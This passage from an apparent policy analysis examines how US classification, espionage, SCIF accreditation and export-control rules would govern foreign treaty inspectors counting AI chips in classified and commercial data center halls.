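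The President does not have the final say on every disclosure. Depending on the procedure, the final decision to declassify intelligence can belong to the originating agency, the President or Congress (Congressional Research Service, 2025). In *New York Times v. CIA* (2020), a federal appeals court held that even a President's declassification must follow established procedures, and it refused to treat his public remarks as a declassification. A provider should therefore want a written order before it opens the hall, rather than rely on the President's public remarks.

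### What "authorized" means in the espionage statutes

A President cannot suspend a criminal statute, but the main espionage laws either leave authorization to the executive branch or require a guilty state of mind, which someone making an authorized disclosure is unlikely to have.

| Statute | Who could be liable at an inspection | Information covered | What makes a disclosure lawful |
|---|---|---|---|
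| 18 USC 793 | The operator, a government escort or the inspector | Information relating to the national defense, even if no one has classified it | For someone who holds the information lawfully, the recipient must be "entitled to receive it" |
| 18 USC 794 | The same people | National defense information given to a foreign government | No authorization clause, but prosecutors must prove intent or reason to believe that it would injure the United States or benefit a foreign nation |
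| 18 USC 798 | The same people | Classified information about codes and communications intelligence | Authorization from the President, or from the head of an agency he has designated for communications intelligence |
| 50 USC 783 | A US official who discloses, or a foreign representative who receives from one | Classified information | For the official, specific authorization from the President or the head of his agency; for the recipient, special authorization from the head of the agency that controls the information |

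Section 793 does not define "entitled". In *United States v. Morison* (1988), which concerned a Navy analyst who gave satellite photographs to a magazine publisher, a federal appeals court used the government's classification rules to interpret the word. A valid foreign disclosure decision should therefore entitle the inspector to the information it covers, but it would not protect an escort who showed him more. The section also punishes some gross negligence, so an escort who carelessly let the inspector leave with a classified document could be at risk of prosecution.

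An official who carries out a written disclosure decision would be hard to prosecute under Section 794. Read literally, the section could cover any useful inspection, since each one benefits a foreign nation in some way, and even ordinary intelligence sharing with allies. But in *Gorin v. United States* (1941), a case under an earlier version of the statute, the Supreme Court read the intent requirement to mean that the accused acted in bad faith.

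Section 783 has the strictest wording, since it requires specific authorization. A treaty clause that promises "access to declared facilities" might not be specific enough to cover classified rack counts. A written decision that names the hall, the information and the recipient would be much safer. The inspector should want to see one from the head of the agency that controls the information, because his protection depends on it.

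Section 798 matters if the hall contains encryption equipment or processes intercepted communications. The Army's approval would not extend to encryption equipment, so the simplest solution is to cover that equipment so the inspector cannot see it.

### Nuclear data and allied secrets

The clearest legal limit on the President's authority concerns Restricted Data, the Atomic Energy Act's term for information about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material, and the use of that material to produce energy. The Act protects this information as soon as it exists, without any official having to classify it. Section 6.2(a) of Executive Order 13526 leaves Restricted Data to the Act, so revoking the order would not remove that protection.

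The Act has its own procedures. The Department of Energy can remove the protection if publication would pose no undue risk to national security, but it must decide jointly with the Department of Defense when the data mainly concerns the military use of weapons. The President settles any disagreement. Disclosure to a foreign government requires an agreement for cooperation, which must go before Congress. For military cooperation, the recipient must also be contributing substantially to mutual defense with the United States, which a rival could not do. The Act has also constrained nuclear inspections, as a later section explains.

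The chip count is very unlikely to be Restricted Data, because it describes commercial computers. The registry of what those chips ran could contain Restricted Data if an agency uses the hall to simulate nuclear weapons. In that case, the President could order disclosure of the count but could not use the same order to disclose the registry.

Under Executive Order 13526, agencies must protect foreign government information at least as well as the supplying government requires, and they presume that its unauthorized disclosure damages national security. Department of Defense guidance on sharing such information calls for written consent from the supplying government. If the British government has put intelligence data in the Secret hall, the US agency that rents the hall cannot consent on Britain's behalf.

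Even a chip count could contain foreign government information, which the order defines to include information that the United States produces under a joint arrangement if either the information or the arrangement must remain confidential. For example, if an ally secretly pays for 40 of the 400 racks, a list of racks by customer would reveal the arrangement, though the total might not.

US law would probably let a President order the disclosure of a secret shared by an ally, unless a statute prohibited it, but the ally would trust the United States less. In May 2017, President Trump told Russia's foreign minister and ambassador about an Islamic State plot, reportedly using intelligence from an ally, and then claimed an "absolute right" to share it. No court stopped him, but the ally was free to share less intelligence with the United States afterward.

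### Showing the inspector the count while keeping it secret

Suppose the Army has classified the number of chips in the Secret hall, and the United States wants an inspector to confirm it. The government could either authorize the inspector to receive the number or declassify it so that anyone may have it.

The Army's disclosure official would write a decision allowing one recipient to learn one fact, the number of AI chips in the hall, for one purpose. If the recipient's permitted level was too low, the request would go to the Secretary, the Deputy Secretary or the interagency committee. The inspector's government would provide a security assurance. The Army would then add the permission to the provider's contract and guidance, because the operator needs her own written authority to take part. During the inspection, the host team would cover the screens and labels, and the inspector would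 count 400 racks with 72 chips in each.

The number would still be Secret after the inspector finished. His report would have to go through government channels, and the inspectorate could not publish it or send it to a treaty party that the disclosure decision did not cover. With 30 parties, the United States would have to approve disclosure to all of them or let the inspectorate tell the others only that the count matched. The advantage is that the United States would keep control over future disclosures. The inspector would still know this year's number, but the Army could refuse another count next year if the treaty allowed it.

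### Declassifying the count

Different officials decide whether to declassify information. Under section 3.1 of Executive Order 13526, the official who classified the number can declassify it, as can that person's successor, a supervisor with classification authority or an official with delegated power. The Director of National Intelligence can also declassify information about intelligence sources, methods and activities after consulting the agency that originated it. These officials don't need to judge whether a particular foreign government can be trusted.

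Officials need a reason to declassify a number such as a chip count. The usual reason is that the number no longer meets the standards for classification, which require an official to be able to identify or describe the damage that its release would cause. This may be difficult for commercial chips in an ordinary rack. In exceptional cases, an agency can also declassify information that still meets the standards if the public interest in disclosure outweighs the damage. A treaty that depended on published chip counts could plausibly justify this, but the decision is at the agency's discretion.

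The inspectorate has little power to force the decision. The order allows members of the public to request declassification reviews, but intelligence agencies do not have to accept such requests from foreign governments or their representatives. The provider's cleared staff could challenge the classification and appeal to an interagency panel, whose decisions only the President can overturn, but this would be slow. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) put the panel's backlog at more than 1,200 appeals, over half of which were there because agencies had missed deadlines.

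Once the Army has declassified and released the number, the inspectorate can circulate it freely. The Army would find it very hard to reverse the decision. Reclassification requires the agency head's written approval and a reasonable prospect of recovering the information without drawing undue attention to it, and there is no such prospect once the number is in an international database.

Even then, declassification alone would not give the inspector access, because it would change only the status of what he came to count. The NISPOM's ban on giving foreigners non-public government information would still apply, so the Army would have to publish the number or amend the contract. The site would also still need covers or a restricted route to keep him from the other secrets in the hall.

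### When harmless facts become secret together

The main risk of declassifying the count is what people can work out from it. Section 1.7(e) of Executive Order 13526 allows an agency to classify a compilation of unclassified facts if together they reveal an additional association or relationship that meets the standards for classification and that none of them reveals alone.

The count of 28,800 chips is enough to estimate the hall's computing capacity. If each chip performs 10^15 useful operations per second, as assumed earlier, the hall could perform 10^25 operations in about four days. The customer's name would show which agency has that capacity, counts from two successive years would show how fast it is growing, and hourly power readings would suggest when the agency is busy. An agency might allow the release of each fact separately but still classify a table containing all four.

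This creates a problem for a treaty under which inspectors collect facts over many years. The US government can classify information that it owns, produces or controls, but it does not control a table that an international inspectorate builds from its own notes. An agency that foresees such a table has a reason to withhold facts from the start, even those that are harmless on their own.

That argument can go too far, because almost any fact could contribute to some future picture. The order requires more than a general worry that facts add up, so the agency should be able to name the relationship that the compilation would reveal and describe the damage. For the chip count, it would be sensible for the agency to list the combinations it will not release, such as the count with the customer's name, and allow the count outside those combinations. A combined figure for the two classified halls,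 32,400 chips, would reveal less about either customer, but the inspectorate could check it only by counting in both halls.

The order bars agencies from classifying information to conceal violations of law or to prevent embarrassment. An agency therefore could not properly classify the count to hide that the hall held more chips than a binding treaty allowed. But the order gives outsiders no right to enforce this in court, so an inspectorate that suspected such a motive would have to raise it with the US government.

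### Is the barrier legal or political?

The barrier is arguably a legal one. The operator can lose her job and face prosecution if she shows the inspector something without authority, and a government escort is in much the same position. Neither can rely on a treaty's general promise of access. Disclosure officials also have limits on what they can authorize, and the Atomic Energy Act applies even to the President. Congress could also pass a law prohibiting disclosures to AI inspectors, and Egan does not establish that a President could ignore it. US negotiators who say that the law prevents an inspection may therefore be accurately describing what everyone on the site is allowed to do.

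The argument that the barriers are political rests on the President's power over the rules. Presidents issued the executive orders and can change them, and the National Disclosure Policy rests on presidential authority and provides for exceptions. Under most of the criminal statutes, whether a disclosure is a crime depends on authorization that the President or his agency heads can give. In July 2026, President Trump said that Bill Pulte, a member of his administration, could declassify "whatever" he wanted (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump says Pulte can declassify ‘whatever’ he wants*). Another treaty party might reasonably ask why a President cannot release one chip count if he can delegate that much.

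The case that the barrier is political is stronger for the chip count. No statute discussed here specifically forbids a President to disclose how many commercial chips an Army hall contains. He could have the number declassified or direct its release to an inspectorate, so a US refusal would be a choice, possibly a good one. For Restricted Data, the barrier is legal, because a presidential order cannot replace the procedures in the Atomic Energy Act. A registry of jobs could contain both kinds of information, so an agency would have to sort it before anyone could say what the President was free to release.

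The legal case is also right that a President's decision doesn't help the operator until someone has written it down, obtained any necessary assurances and changed her company's instructions. A former official quoted by DiMolfetta warned that careless declassification could expose methods of breaking into computers, endanger relationships with foreign governments and get people killed. Disclosing a chip count would rarely do any of these things, but an agency has to check before ruling them out.

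### Inspectors from rivals, allies and international bodies

The foreign disclosure rules nearly contradict themselves when an inspector comes from a rival state, because they require his government to promise to protect the information, and that government may be the one from which the United States most wants to keep it. A Chinese security assurance might stop the inspector from leaking the chip count to the press, but it would not stop Chinese intelligence from using it. The United States should therefore assume that anything a Chinese inspector sees will reach Beijing. If it can accept Beijing knowing the count, it may have little reason to keep the count secret from anyone else, and declassifying it may be more honest. If it cannot, it should keep him out of the hall or arrange the visit so that he learns only what it has decided to reveal.

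An ally's inspector is the easiest to authorize. His government may already have a security agreement with the United States, a record of protecting US secrets, and permission to receive the relevant category of information up to a set classification level. The Army could let him count the racks under a narrow decision and keep the number classified Secret. The weakness for the treaty is that a rival would have to take an American ally's word that the count was correct, and the ally could give no details without US permission.

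The United States could authorize disclosure to an international inspectorate, since both Executive Order 13526 and NDP-1 cover disclosures to international organizations. But meeting the tests for disclosure would be harder, because the inspectorate would need secure storage, vetted staff and a way to punish leaks. It would probably employ people from rival states and report to their governments, so a disclosure decision would have to specify which staff may see the number and what they may tell the member states.

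Hiring American inspectors would not solve this. The Federation of American Scientists' *Visits and Personnel Exchanges*, a chapter of the same older handbook, explains that US citizens who represent an international organization may receive only information authorized for that organization. An American inspector with a Top Secret clearance from a previous job would have no more right to the chip count than a foreign colleague.

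## Intelligence facilities and systems: what a visit does to their accreditation

Suppose the United States has authorized an inspector to learn how many AI chips the Top Secret hall holds. He has to enter the hall to count them, and the hall is probably a SCIF. The agency that accredited it must be confident that the room and its computers are still secure after he leaves. If the agency is not confident, it can close the hall.

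### What makes a Top Secret hall a SCIF

Intelligence Community Directive 705, published as ODNI's *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), requires agencies to process, store, use and discuss all sensitive compartmented information (SCI) in accredited SCIFs. Secret and Top Secret information outside SCI does not necessarily need a SCIF, according to defense construction guidance reproduced by EverySpec, an online library of government specifications. A hall that held only Top Secret weapons data could be an open storage area, which Fisher (2026), in *Modernizing the Secure Area*, describes as the most common type of secure workspace. The Top Secret hall on the invented campus serves intelligence agencies, so what follows assumes it is a SCIF.

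The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) sets out the detailed rules. The suggested standard wall has three layers of wallboard and runs from the true floor to the true ceiling, with sealant at both ends. People outside should be unable to understand even loud speech inside. A SCIF has only one primary door. Automated entry systems must check any two of a badge, a PIN and a physical trait such as a fingerprint. They may admit an unauthorized person no more than once in 10,000 attempts.

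Computers also give off stray signals that can reveal the data they are processing. The government calls protection against this TEMPEST, and it also covers sound and vibration, according to construction guidance hosted by WBDG, a building design library. A TEMPEST specialist reviews the plans for each SCIF and may recommend shielding.

The provider cannot accredit the room, even if it owns the building. Directive 705 gives that power to the head of the intelligence agency concerned, who may delegate it to one named accrediting official. The computers in the room need a separate approval from an authorizing official, and Directive 503 governs how intelligence agencies manage the security of those systems. Counting racks affects only the room's accreditation, but plugging a device into a rack also affects the computers' approval.

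Two more directives cover the information itself. Directive 703 deals with protecting classified intelligence, and Directive 403 with its disclosure and release to foreigners. In disclosure practice, showing someone information is disclosure and giving them a copy to keep is release, though export law uses "release" more broadly. An inspector allowed into the room would still need permission to read a rack count, and separate permission to take the page away.

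### Which versions apply

Directive 705 dates from May 2010, and a later amendment only updated which office is responsible for the standards. It appears with the other three in ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives*, an archived list with a notice that intelligence policies are "under review for compliance with Executive direction". No replacement seems to have appeared, but anyone drafting inspection rules should ask ODNI for current copies, especially of the standard on sharing SCIFs. ODNI's *Standards for the Accreditation and Reciprocal Use of Sensitive Compartmented Information* (2010) is still online, but the 2021 specifications cite an edition from December 2016.

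The specifications are about to change. In January 2025, the Director of National Intelligence told operators to bring all SCIFs up to Directive 705's requirements by the end of 2028, according to Fisher. *Leasing SCIF Space* (Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore, 2025) described new shielding rules that would force many operators to rebuild. On 4 May 2026, the government withdrew its demand for compliance plans, according to Cushman & Wakefield's *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* (2026). The property firm says that version 1.5.1 of the specifications, from July 2021, still applies, but that a revision is coming and existing SCIFs may have to meet it. Fisher still gave the 2028 deadline in July 2026, so it is unclear whether that deadline applies.

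Directive 705 lets an agency run an older SCIF under the rules in force when it last accredited the room. To be re-accredited, the room must meet the current rules or get a waiver. An inspection that led to re-accreditation could therefore require a provider to rebuild walls that the inspection had not affected.

### Mitigations and waivers

If an inspection conflicts with a standard, the accrediting official can approve a mitigation, which is a different method that protects the room at least as well. Some requirements, such as the approved combination lock, allow no substitute.

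If the room would fall short of the standards, the agency needs a waiver. The accrediting official can request one in writing but cannot grant it. Only the agency head, or one senior official chosen by the head, can do that. The request must describe the mission need and the exact deviations, and the agency must report an approved waiver to the National Counterintelligence and Security Center within 30 days. An agency also needs a waiver to exceed the standards, so an extra-strong partition to keep secrets from inspectors might require one.

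Directive 705 does not define "mission need". An agency could argue that its mission is intelligence and that an inspection only gets in the way. A written instruction from the President to support the inspection would make a waiver much easier to justify. Without one, the agency would more likely be cautious, particularly if a complaint published by AFCEA, a defense electronics association, is correct that agencies now treat Directive 705 as a compliance exercise and no longer as a way to manage overall risk.

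A waiver under Directive 705 covers only physical and technical standards. It would not make the inspector eligible for SCI or authorize anyone to show him intelligence. Directive 704 (ODNI 2008) governs eligibility for SCI.

### Who would decide on each action

None of these texts mentions treaty inspectors. The middle column applies their rules on visitors, devices and systems to an inspection, and the last column is inference.

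| What the inspector does | Who would have to agree | Would the room or computers need new approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Enters under escort | The site's security officer, using visitor procedures that the accrediting official has approved | No, unless something goes wrong |
| Brings in a camera, power meter or laptop | The accrediting official, and the TEMPEST specialist if the device transmits | No, if it leaves with him and never connects to a classified system |
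| Leaves a sensor behind | The accrediting official, and usually the TEMPEST specialist and the system's authorizing official | Probably a review of the room, and a new system authorization if the sensor connects to the computers |
| Carries out a log file | A foreign disclosure official, and the site under its rules for storage media | No |
| Reads a chip's firmware | The accrediting official and the system's authorizing official | Possibly a review of the system |

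### An uncleared inspector enters under escort

The specifications allow uncleared people into a SCIF if cleared escorts watch them the whole time. Lights or signs must warn the staff that visitors are present, and a log records each visitor's citizenship and reason for coming. These visitor rules do not exclude foreigners, though they were presumably written for repair workers and not for officials from a rival country.

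Foreigners can enter a SCIF without an escort only in narrow cases. The specifications allow this for cleared officers from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, but not from other countries, if the SCIF contains only information they may see and the accrediting official agrees.

Escorting visitors is enough if the staff can keep all classified material out of sight. That is difficult in an area for storing compartmented information, which visitors may enter only when the material they are not cleared for is in containers. A running server is not in a container, so the rule, read literally, could require the provider to remove the storage drives before the visit, although an accrediting official might accept locked, opaque rack doors as a mitigation.

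Shutting down the computers would blank the screens and stop the stray signals, but the data would still be on the drives. A four-hour shutdown of the hall's 3,600 chips would also lose 14,400 chip-hours of computing.

The specifications do not require re-accreditation after an escorted visit. However, the security officer must immediately report anything that affects the SCIF's security. An accrediting official who finds conditions unsatisfactory can suspend or revoke the accreditation. The site must then move all the SCI elsewhere and close the SCIF until it fixes the problem. In the Top Secret hall, that would mean moving the data in 50 racks.

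A routine rack count should not lead to a search for listening devices. If the inspector slipped away from his escort for ten minutes, though, the agency might want to search the hall before using it again. Only teams that the US government runs or sponsors may carry out that search, so the inspectorate could not use its own team instead.

Losing accreditation could put a hall out of use for a long time. Stolley and colleagues say accreditation typically takes 12 to 18 months. A shortcut may be possible, because the specifications allow a SCIF that has been unaccredited for less than a year to be re-accredited, as long as the site has kept the facility under Secret-level control.

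### Cameras, power meters and laptops

An escort watching an inspector cannot see what the inspector's laptop is recording, so the specifications have separate rules for devices, sorted by risk. A calculator is low risk and can come in without special measures. Portable computers are medium risk, because someone can physically disable the features that record or transmit. Cameras and anything with Wi-Fi or Bluetooth are high risk.

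Even a high-risk device can enter if it is government- or contractor-owned, serves official business, and has safeguards that reduce its risk to low. "Government" here presumably means the US government, so a camera belonging to the host team would qualify but an inspectorate's would not. The accrediting official could let an escort take agreed photographs with the host team's camera, and an official could review them before the inspector received copies.

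An inspectorate would have two further problems with its own equipment. Sites that admit medium- or high-risk devices must require users to agree that the US government may seize a device and examine it forensically. An inspectorate whose laptop held notes on another country's data centers could hardly accept that. The specifications also bar a device from returning to a SCIF if someone has taken it out of the United States and left it unattended. Equipment carried from country to country would soon be barred under this rule, so the inspectorate would need to keep a set at each site.

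Power meters are not on the lists. A meter that stores readings is probably medium risk, because the specifications treat data storage as a vulnerability, while one with only a display could be low risk. Measuring the feed outside the hall would avoid the device rules. The TEMPEST specialist might still object to a meter that samples thousands of times a second, because rapid changes in power can reveal far more about what a computer is doing than an hourly average would.

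### A sensor that stays in the hall

A sensor that stays after the visit is harder to approve because it runs unattended at night. If it is wireless, the accrediting official, the TEMPEST specialist and the official who approves the computer systems must all agree before it is brought in. If it uses a cable, the site should route the cable through the same opening as the others and label its exact purpose.

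The specifications also prohibit electronic systems with parts both inside and outside the SCIF, unless the accrediting official approves them or they are necessary for security or safety. This rule appears in a passage on emergency alarms, so it may not strictly apply to a treaty sensor, but an accrediting official would probably ask the same questions about one.

Intelligence facilities must have a security review at least every five years, and changes to the building are one of the grounds for an earlier one. A sensor on the power supply would probably bring the next review forward. A network tap could also require a new system authorization, as it could under the NISPOM.

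The government could remove the sensor later. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) issue emergency directives to protect national security systems, including those that companies run for agencies. A reasonably suspected threat can be enough to justify a directive if the threat is substantial. If the director came to distrust a treaty sensor, he or she could presumably order it disconnected that day. A treaty that relied on such sensors would need to set a deadline for the United States to explain the gap in the data and specify what inspectors may do in the meantime.

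A camera outside the door would be much easier to arrange. The specifications allow cameras to monitor a SCIF entrance if every component is outside the perimeter and the view does not reveal classified information or anyone's PIN. This provision is meant for the site's own security cameras, but a treaty camera could meet the same conditions. From the corridor, it could detect chips leaving the hall without showing the racks.

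### Carrying out a log file

A log file might show that the hall's chips ran for a total of 2 million hours in a month and which jobs they ran. No escort, shutdown or facility waiver would let the inspector take that file off the site. Directive 503 requires the site to control storage media going in and out, and the file's contents must either be declassified or be covered by a foreign disclosure decision that lets the inspector keep a copy.

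Sending the file electronically would be harder than printing it, because it would have to pass from a Top Secret network to a less protected one. Agencies do this with specially approved equipment called cross-domain solutions. NSPM-12 makes the NSA director responsible for setting the requirements for this equipment through an interagency committee. If the file held only a few totals, an official could more easily check the figures and copy them onto paper by hand.

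If an agency uses the hall to study other countries' nuclear programs, the Department of Energy might also need to review its job records. Under ODNI's *ICD 703*, the Secretary of Energy and the Director of National Intelligence jointly decide which information about those programs to protect as classified intelligence.

### Reading a chip's firmware

Firmware is the built-in software that controls a chip. An inspector might want to read it to check that nobody has disabled a feature that reports how the chip is used. To read the firmware, someone has to connect a reading device to a machine that has processed intelligence.

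The closest rules in the specifications concern diagnostic equipment for maintenance. Staff must control this equipment inside a SCIF and prevent classified data from moving onto the equipment. The reader would therefore probably have to stay in the hall, and the inspector could take out only a result that officials had cleared.

Staff could avoid shutting down the whole hall by taking one board out of a rack and reading it on a bench with no network connection, so that the reader never touches the running system. But the agency might then want to treat the board like a broken copier, for which the specifications require staff to erase the temporary memory and destroy the permanent memory. The firmware is in permanent memory, so the inspector would have to finish before staff destroyed it.

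### When several agencies share the hall

Each agency can accept risks only for its own secrets, so if several agencies share a hall, each of them must consent. The specifications set this out for allied officers who work inside US SCIFs. The host agency must give the other agencies in the space at least 30 days' written notice before assigning such an officer there. If the arrangement needs a waiver, each affected agency decides whether to accept the risk, remove its systems or add protections.

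These rules do not cover treaty inspectors, but agencies would probably demand at least as much before admitting someone from a rival country. Thirty days' notice would rule out a surprise inspection, and an agency that removed its systems before the inspectors arrived would look as if it were hiding chips. It would be better for the agencies to agree in advance on a standard visit, with fixed routes and covers, that the host could allow at short notice.

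Suppose four agencies share the Top Secret hall, each with its own computers, and an inspectorate wants to leave a sensor connected to all of them and take away the readings. The inspectorate could need nine decisions: one on the room, four on the computer systems and four on disclosure. If only one agency used the hall, it would need three. If all four agencies used the host's computers, it would need six, because only one system would need approval.

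A waiver would also make the hall harder to share. Intelligence agencies must accept one another's SCIFs as accredited, but only if they have no waivers. If the host obtained a waiver for the inspection, another agency could refuse to share the hall, and the provider might lose a customer.

### How Secret halls differ

The Secret hall holds no SCI, so Directive 705 does not apply to it. The oversight agency approves the room under the NISPOM, and the inspector needs no SCIF waiver. The cloud service has its own approval system. The Department of Defense sorts cloud services by impact level. Level 2 is for public and other low-sensitivity information, Levels 4 and 5 are for more sensitive unclassified work, and Level 6 is for information classified up to Secret, while Top Secret work is outside this scale.

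The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) gives a cloud service a provisional authorization at one of these levels. Each military customer's own authorizing official then decides whether to use the service. An escorted rack count should not affect either decision because it changes nothing in the service, but a network tap could affect both. If six customers relied on the same authorization, one tap might require seven reviews, one by DISA and one by each customer.

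The rules for classified clouds are also under review. NSPM-12, issued in June 2026, gave the interagency Committee on National Security Systems 90 days to identify revisions to its May 2022 cloud security policy, and 90 days to decide which of its other policies to drop or change. The committee had another 90 days, until about December 2026, to make those changes. The memorandum leaves the CIA's commercial cloud services to negotiation between the CIA and the committee, so the rules for a Top Secret hall that the CIA uses may differ from those for other classified clouds.

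## When letting an inspector look counts as an export

Export law can treat showing something to a foreigner in Virginia as sending it to that person's country. It can therefore restrict an inspector's visit to the commercial halls and the unclassified government hall on the hypothetical campus. In the classified halls, it applies in addition to the secrecy rules.

### The two sets of regulations

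The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), 22 CFR Parts 120 to 130. The ITAR cover defense articles (the items on the US Munitions List) and the technical data needed to design, make, operate or repair them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), 15 CFR Parts 730 to 774, which cover most other goods, software and technology, including commercial AI chips. The two regimes do not normally overlap, because the EAR exclude items that the State Department exclusively controls.

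Nearly everything in a commercial hall therefore falls under the EAR, but the Top Secret hall could also contain defense articles. Category XI(b) of the Munitions List covers software specially designed for intelligence purposes that analyzes signals from the electromagnetic spectrum. An AI model that an agency trained to sort intercepted radio traffic might well meet that description. The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2026), a rule published in August, keeps the entry's wording in force until August 2028.

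The EAR and the ITAR define "release" in almost the same words. Under the EAR, a release occurs when a foreign person's "visual or other inspection" of an item reveals technology or source code (BIS, *§ 734.15 Release*). Under the ITAR, the inspection must be of a defense article and must reveal technical data (CustomsMobile, *§ 120.56*). Conversations also count under both, so an operator can make a release by answering an inspector's technical question as well as by opening a cabinet.

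A release to a foreign person inside the United States is called a deemed export. The ITAR definition is in section 120.50 and the EAR definition is in section 734.13. The EAR definition covers technology and source code (a program as people write it) but not object code (the version a machine runs).

Older guidance may cite outdated ITAR section numbers, because the State Department has since renumbered Part 120. For example, Berkeley Lab's *Above EAR99* cites section 120.17 for the definition of a deemed export, but in Lexaris' *22 CFR Part 120*, which lists the sections as of August 2026, 120.17 covers end-use monitoring.

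### What an inspector can see without a release

The word "reveals" matters most for a treaty inspection. An earlier EAR definition, given in COGR's *Overview of ITAR Regulations Handout from February 2001 Session* (2001), counted any "visual inspection by foreign nationals of U.S.-origin equipment and facilities" as a release, so walking past a rack could have been one. Under the current wording, which dates from 2016, an inspector can look at controlled equipment without a release if he learns no controlled technology from it.

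The table applies this test to six things an AI inspector might see. The answers are inferences from the definitions.

| What the inspector sees | Does it normally reveal controlled technology? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chip count | No, because a number does not help anyone design, make or operate a chip | The number is classified and relates to a defense article |
| Serial number | No, because it only identifies the chip | The list also contains test or repair data |
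| Cooling design | Not from the outside of pipes and pumps | Engineering drawings, or an explanation of how a controlled system achieves its performance |
| Network layout | Probably not from the cabling | Configuration files, or details of encryption or interception equipment |
| Training log | Not if it lists only job times and chip-hours | Source code, or notes on how a weapon or intelligence system works |
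| Model weights | Not from a glance at the numbers on a screen | A copy that the inspector takes away |

The chip count is the easiest case in the commercial halls but less certain in the classified ones. The ITAR definition of technical data, in section 120.33, includes classified information relating to a defense article. If the Army has classified the number of chips in the Secret hall, and those chips are part of a system on the Munitions List, the number could be technical data even though it contains no engineering information. That argument is much weaker if the hall contains only commercial servers and ordinary software.

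Seeing that cooling pipes reach each rack is different from learning how to build the cooling system. EAR controls on technology generally cover only information that is peculiarly responsible for an item's controlled performance, and information about much of a data center's plumbing would not qualify. The EAR also does not cover information that a manufacturer has already published, so an inspector could read the equipment's public product manual.

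Logs and weights are harder to handle because an inspector may want copies. He would learn nothing from glancing at billions of numbers, but taking them abroad on a drive would be an actual export. Giving him a password can also require permission. Under section 734.15(b), anyone who uses access information, such as a password, to cause a release of technology needs the same authorization as for exporting it.

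Under the ITAR rule in GovInfo's *§ 120.55 Access Information* (2022), the ability to access properly encrypted technical data is not a release or an export, so an inspector could stand beside an encrypted drive, or perhaps hold it. One condition of the rule, still in the State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025), excludes data intentionally sent to a person in a barred country or stored there. The inspectorate therefore could not rely on the rule to keep an encrypted copy in Beijing.

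In October 2026, the State Department proposed excluding from the Munitions List unclassified descriptions that cover what an item does but not how it does it, according to Mondaq's *Department Of State Proposes Targeted ITAR And USML Decontrols* (2026). Comments were due by 30 November. If the proposal becomes final, a host could worry less about the ITAR when telling an inspector that a system analyzes radio signals, provided that fact is unclassified.

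### Why the inspector's nationality matters

Suppose an inspector was born in Shanghai, became a Canadian citizen and gave up his Chinese citizenship. The ITAR would treat a release to him as an export to both China and Canada, because section 120.50(b), in CustomsMobile's *§ 120.50*, counts every citizenship a person holds or has held, as well as permanent residency. The EAR count only his most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so the same release would be an export to Canada only. The host team therefore can't rely on an inspector's passport alone and needs to know his past and present citizenships and any permanent residency.

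A lawful permanent resident is generally a US person under the export rules but is still a foreign interest under the NISPOM. If she visits for an inspectorate, however, letting her look may also count as a release to her employer, because the ITAR definition of a foreign person includes international organizations.

Section 126.1 of the ITAR lists the countries to which the State Department has a policy of denying exports. In the January 2025 text reproduced by FindLaw, the strictest group consists of China, Iran, North Korea and five other countries. The department has changed the list several times since then, including by removing Ethiopia in September 2026 (Mondaq, *State Department Issues Two New Rules Amending The ITAR*, 2026) and Syria in October (Steptoe, *Important ITAR Update For Syria*, 2026). None of these changes seems to have removed China.

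The two regimes can also treat the same country differently for a time. Steptoe noted that Syria was still subject to the EAR's anti-terrorism controls after it left the ITAR list, because BIS had not issued a matching rule. A host team that checked an inspector's nationality against only one list could misjudge which restrictions apply.

The policy toward China applies to technical data as well as weapons. Section 126.1(e) requires the State Department's approval before anyone transfers a defense article to a barred country or a person acting on its behalf, and the department's policy is to refuse. Anyone who knows of such a transfer must tell the department immediately. If an operator explained a controlled signals system to a Chinese inspector, a colleague who overheard might have to report the operator.

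Under section 126.2, a State Department official can temporarily suspend or modify any ITAR provision, including the denial policy, in the interest of US security and foreign policy. These temporary changes can last for years. The department first used this power for the current wording of Category XI(b) in 2015 and has extended that wording to 2028. But the official cannot use section 126.2 to override a statute, such as Congress's 1990 sanctions restricting arms exports to China. The President can lift those sanctions by reporting that doing so is in the national interest.

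An international inspectorate would have staff of many nationalities, possibly including some from barred countries. Section 126.18 can let an approved organization share unclassified technical data with staff who hold other nationalities, subject to screening and other safeguards (eCFR, *§ 126.18 Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers to employees*). The organization would need separate approval to receive the data, and the exemption would not cover classified data. Before relying on the exemption, the inspectorate would need the State Department to confirm how it applies to Chinese staff.

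Section 125.1(c) could also restrict the inspector's report, with a rule similar to the one in bilateral security agreements. It bars the recipient of authorized technical data from disclosing it to a national of another country without the department's written approval.

### Current controls on chips, model weights and remote computing

US rules on advanced chips mainly restrict where companies may ship them. In January 2026, the Commerce Department began reviewing license applications to sell some advanced chips to China case by case, instead of presuming it would deny them. The restrictions announced before the November summit tightened access again. An inspector who counts chips in Virginia does not receive a chip, so these rules should not stop him.

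For the technology used to design and make the chips, the October 2023 version of the rules exempted deemed exports from its main licensing requirements for advanced chips, although other national security controls could still apply. A provider should check whether later amendments kept that exemption. This should rarely matter during an inspection, because data center operators seldom hold chip design files.

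In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which added an entry specifically for model weights to the EAR's list of controlled items, under export control classification number (ECCN) 4E091. The entry covered the weights of certain advanced models trained with at least 10^26 operations, but not models whose weights were already public. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the framework and told its officials not to enforce it.

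That announcement did not amend the regulations, so a provider should check whether the entry still appears in the current text. If it does, the nonenforcement policy would be some reassurance, but a company handing weights to a foreign government would want written advice. Even without the 2025 control, weights could still need a license because of who would use them or for what purpose, and the weights of a signals intelligence model could be a defense article.

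Remote computing is different because the user gets the benefit of a chip without receiving it. The Commerce Department has generally not treated renting out computing power as an export of the chips. But in May 2025 it warned that a provider may need a license if it knows that a customer based in China will use the computing to train a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The November 2026 restrictions go further for some overseas data centers.

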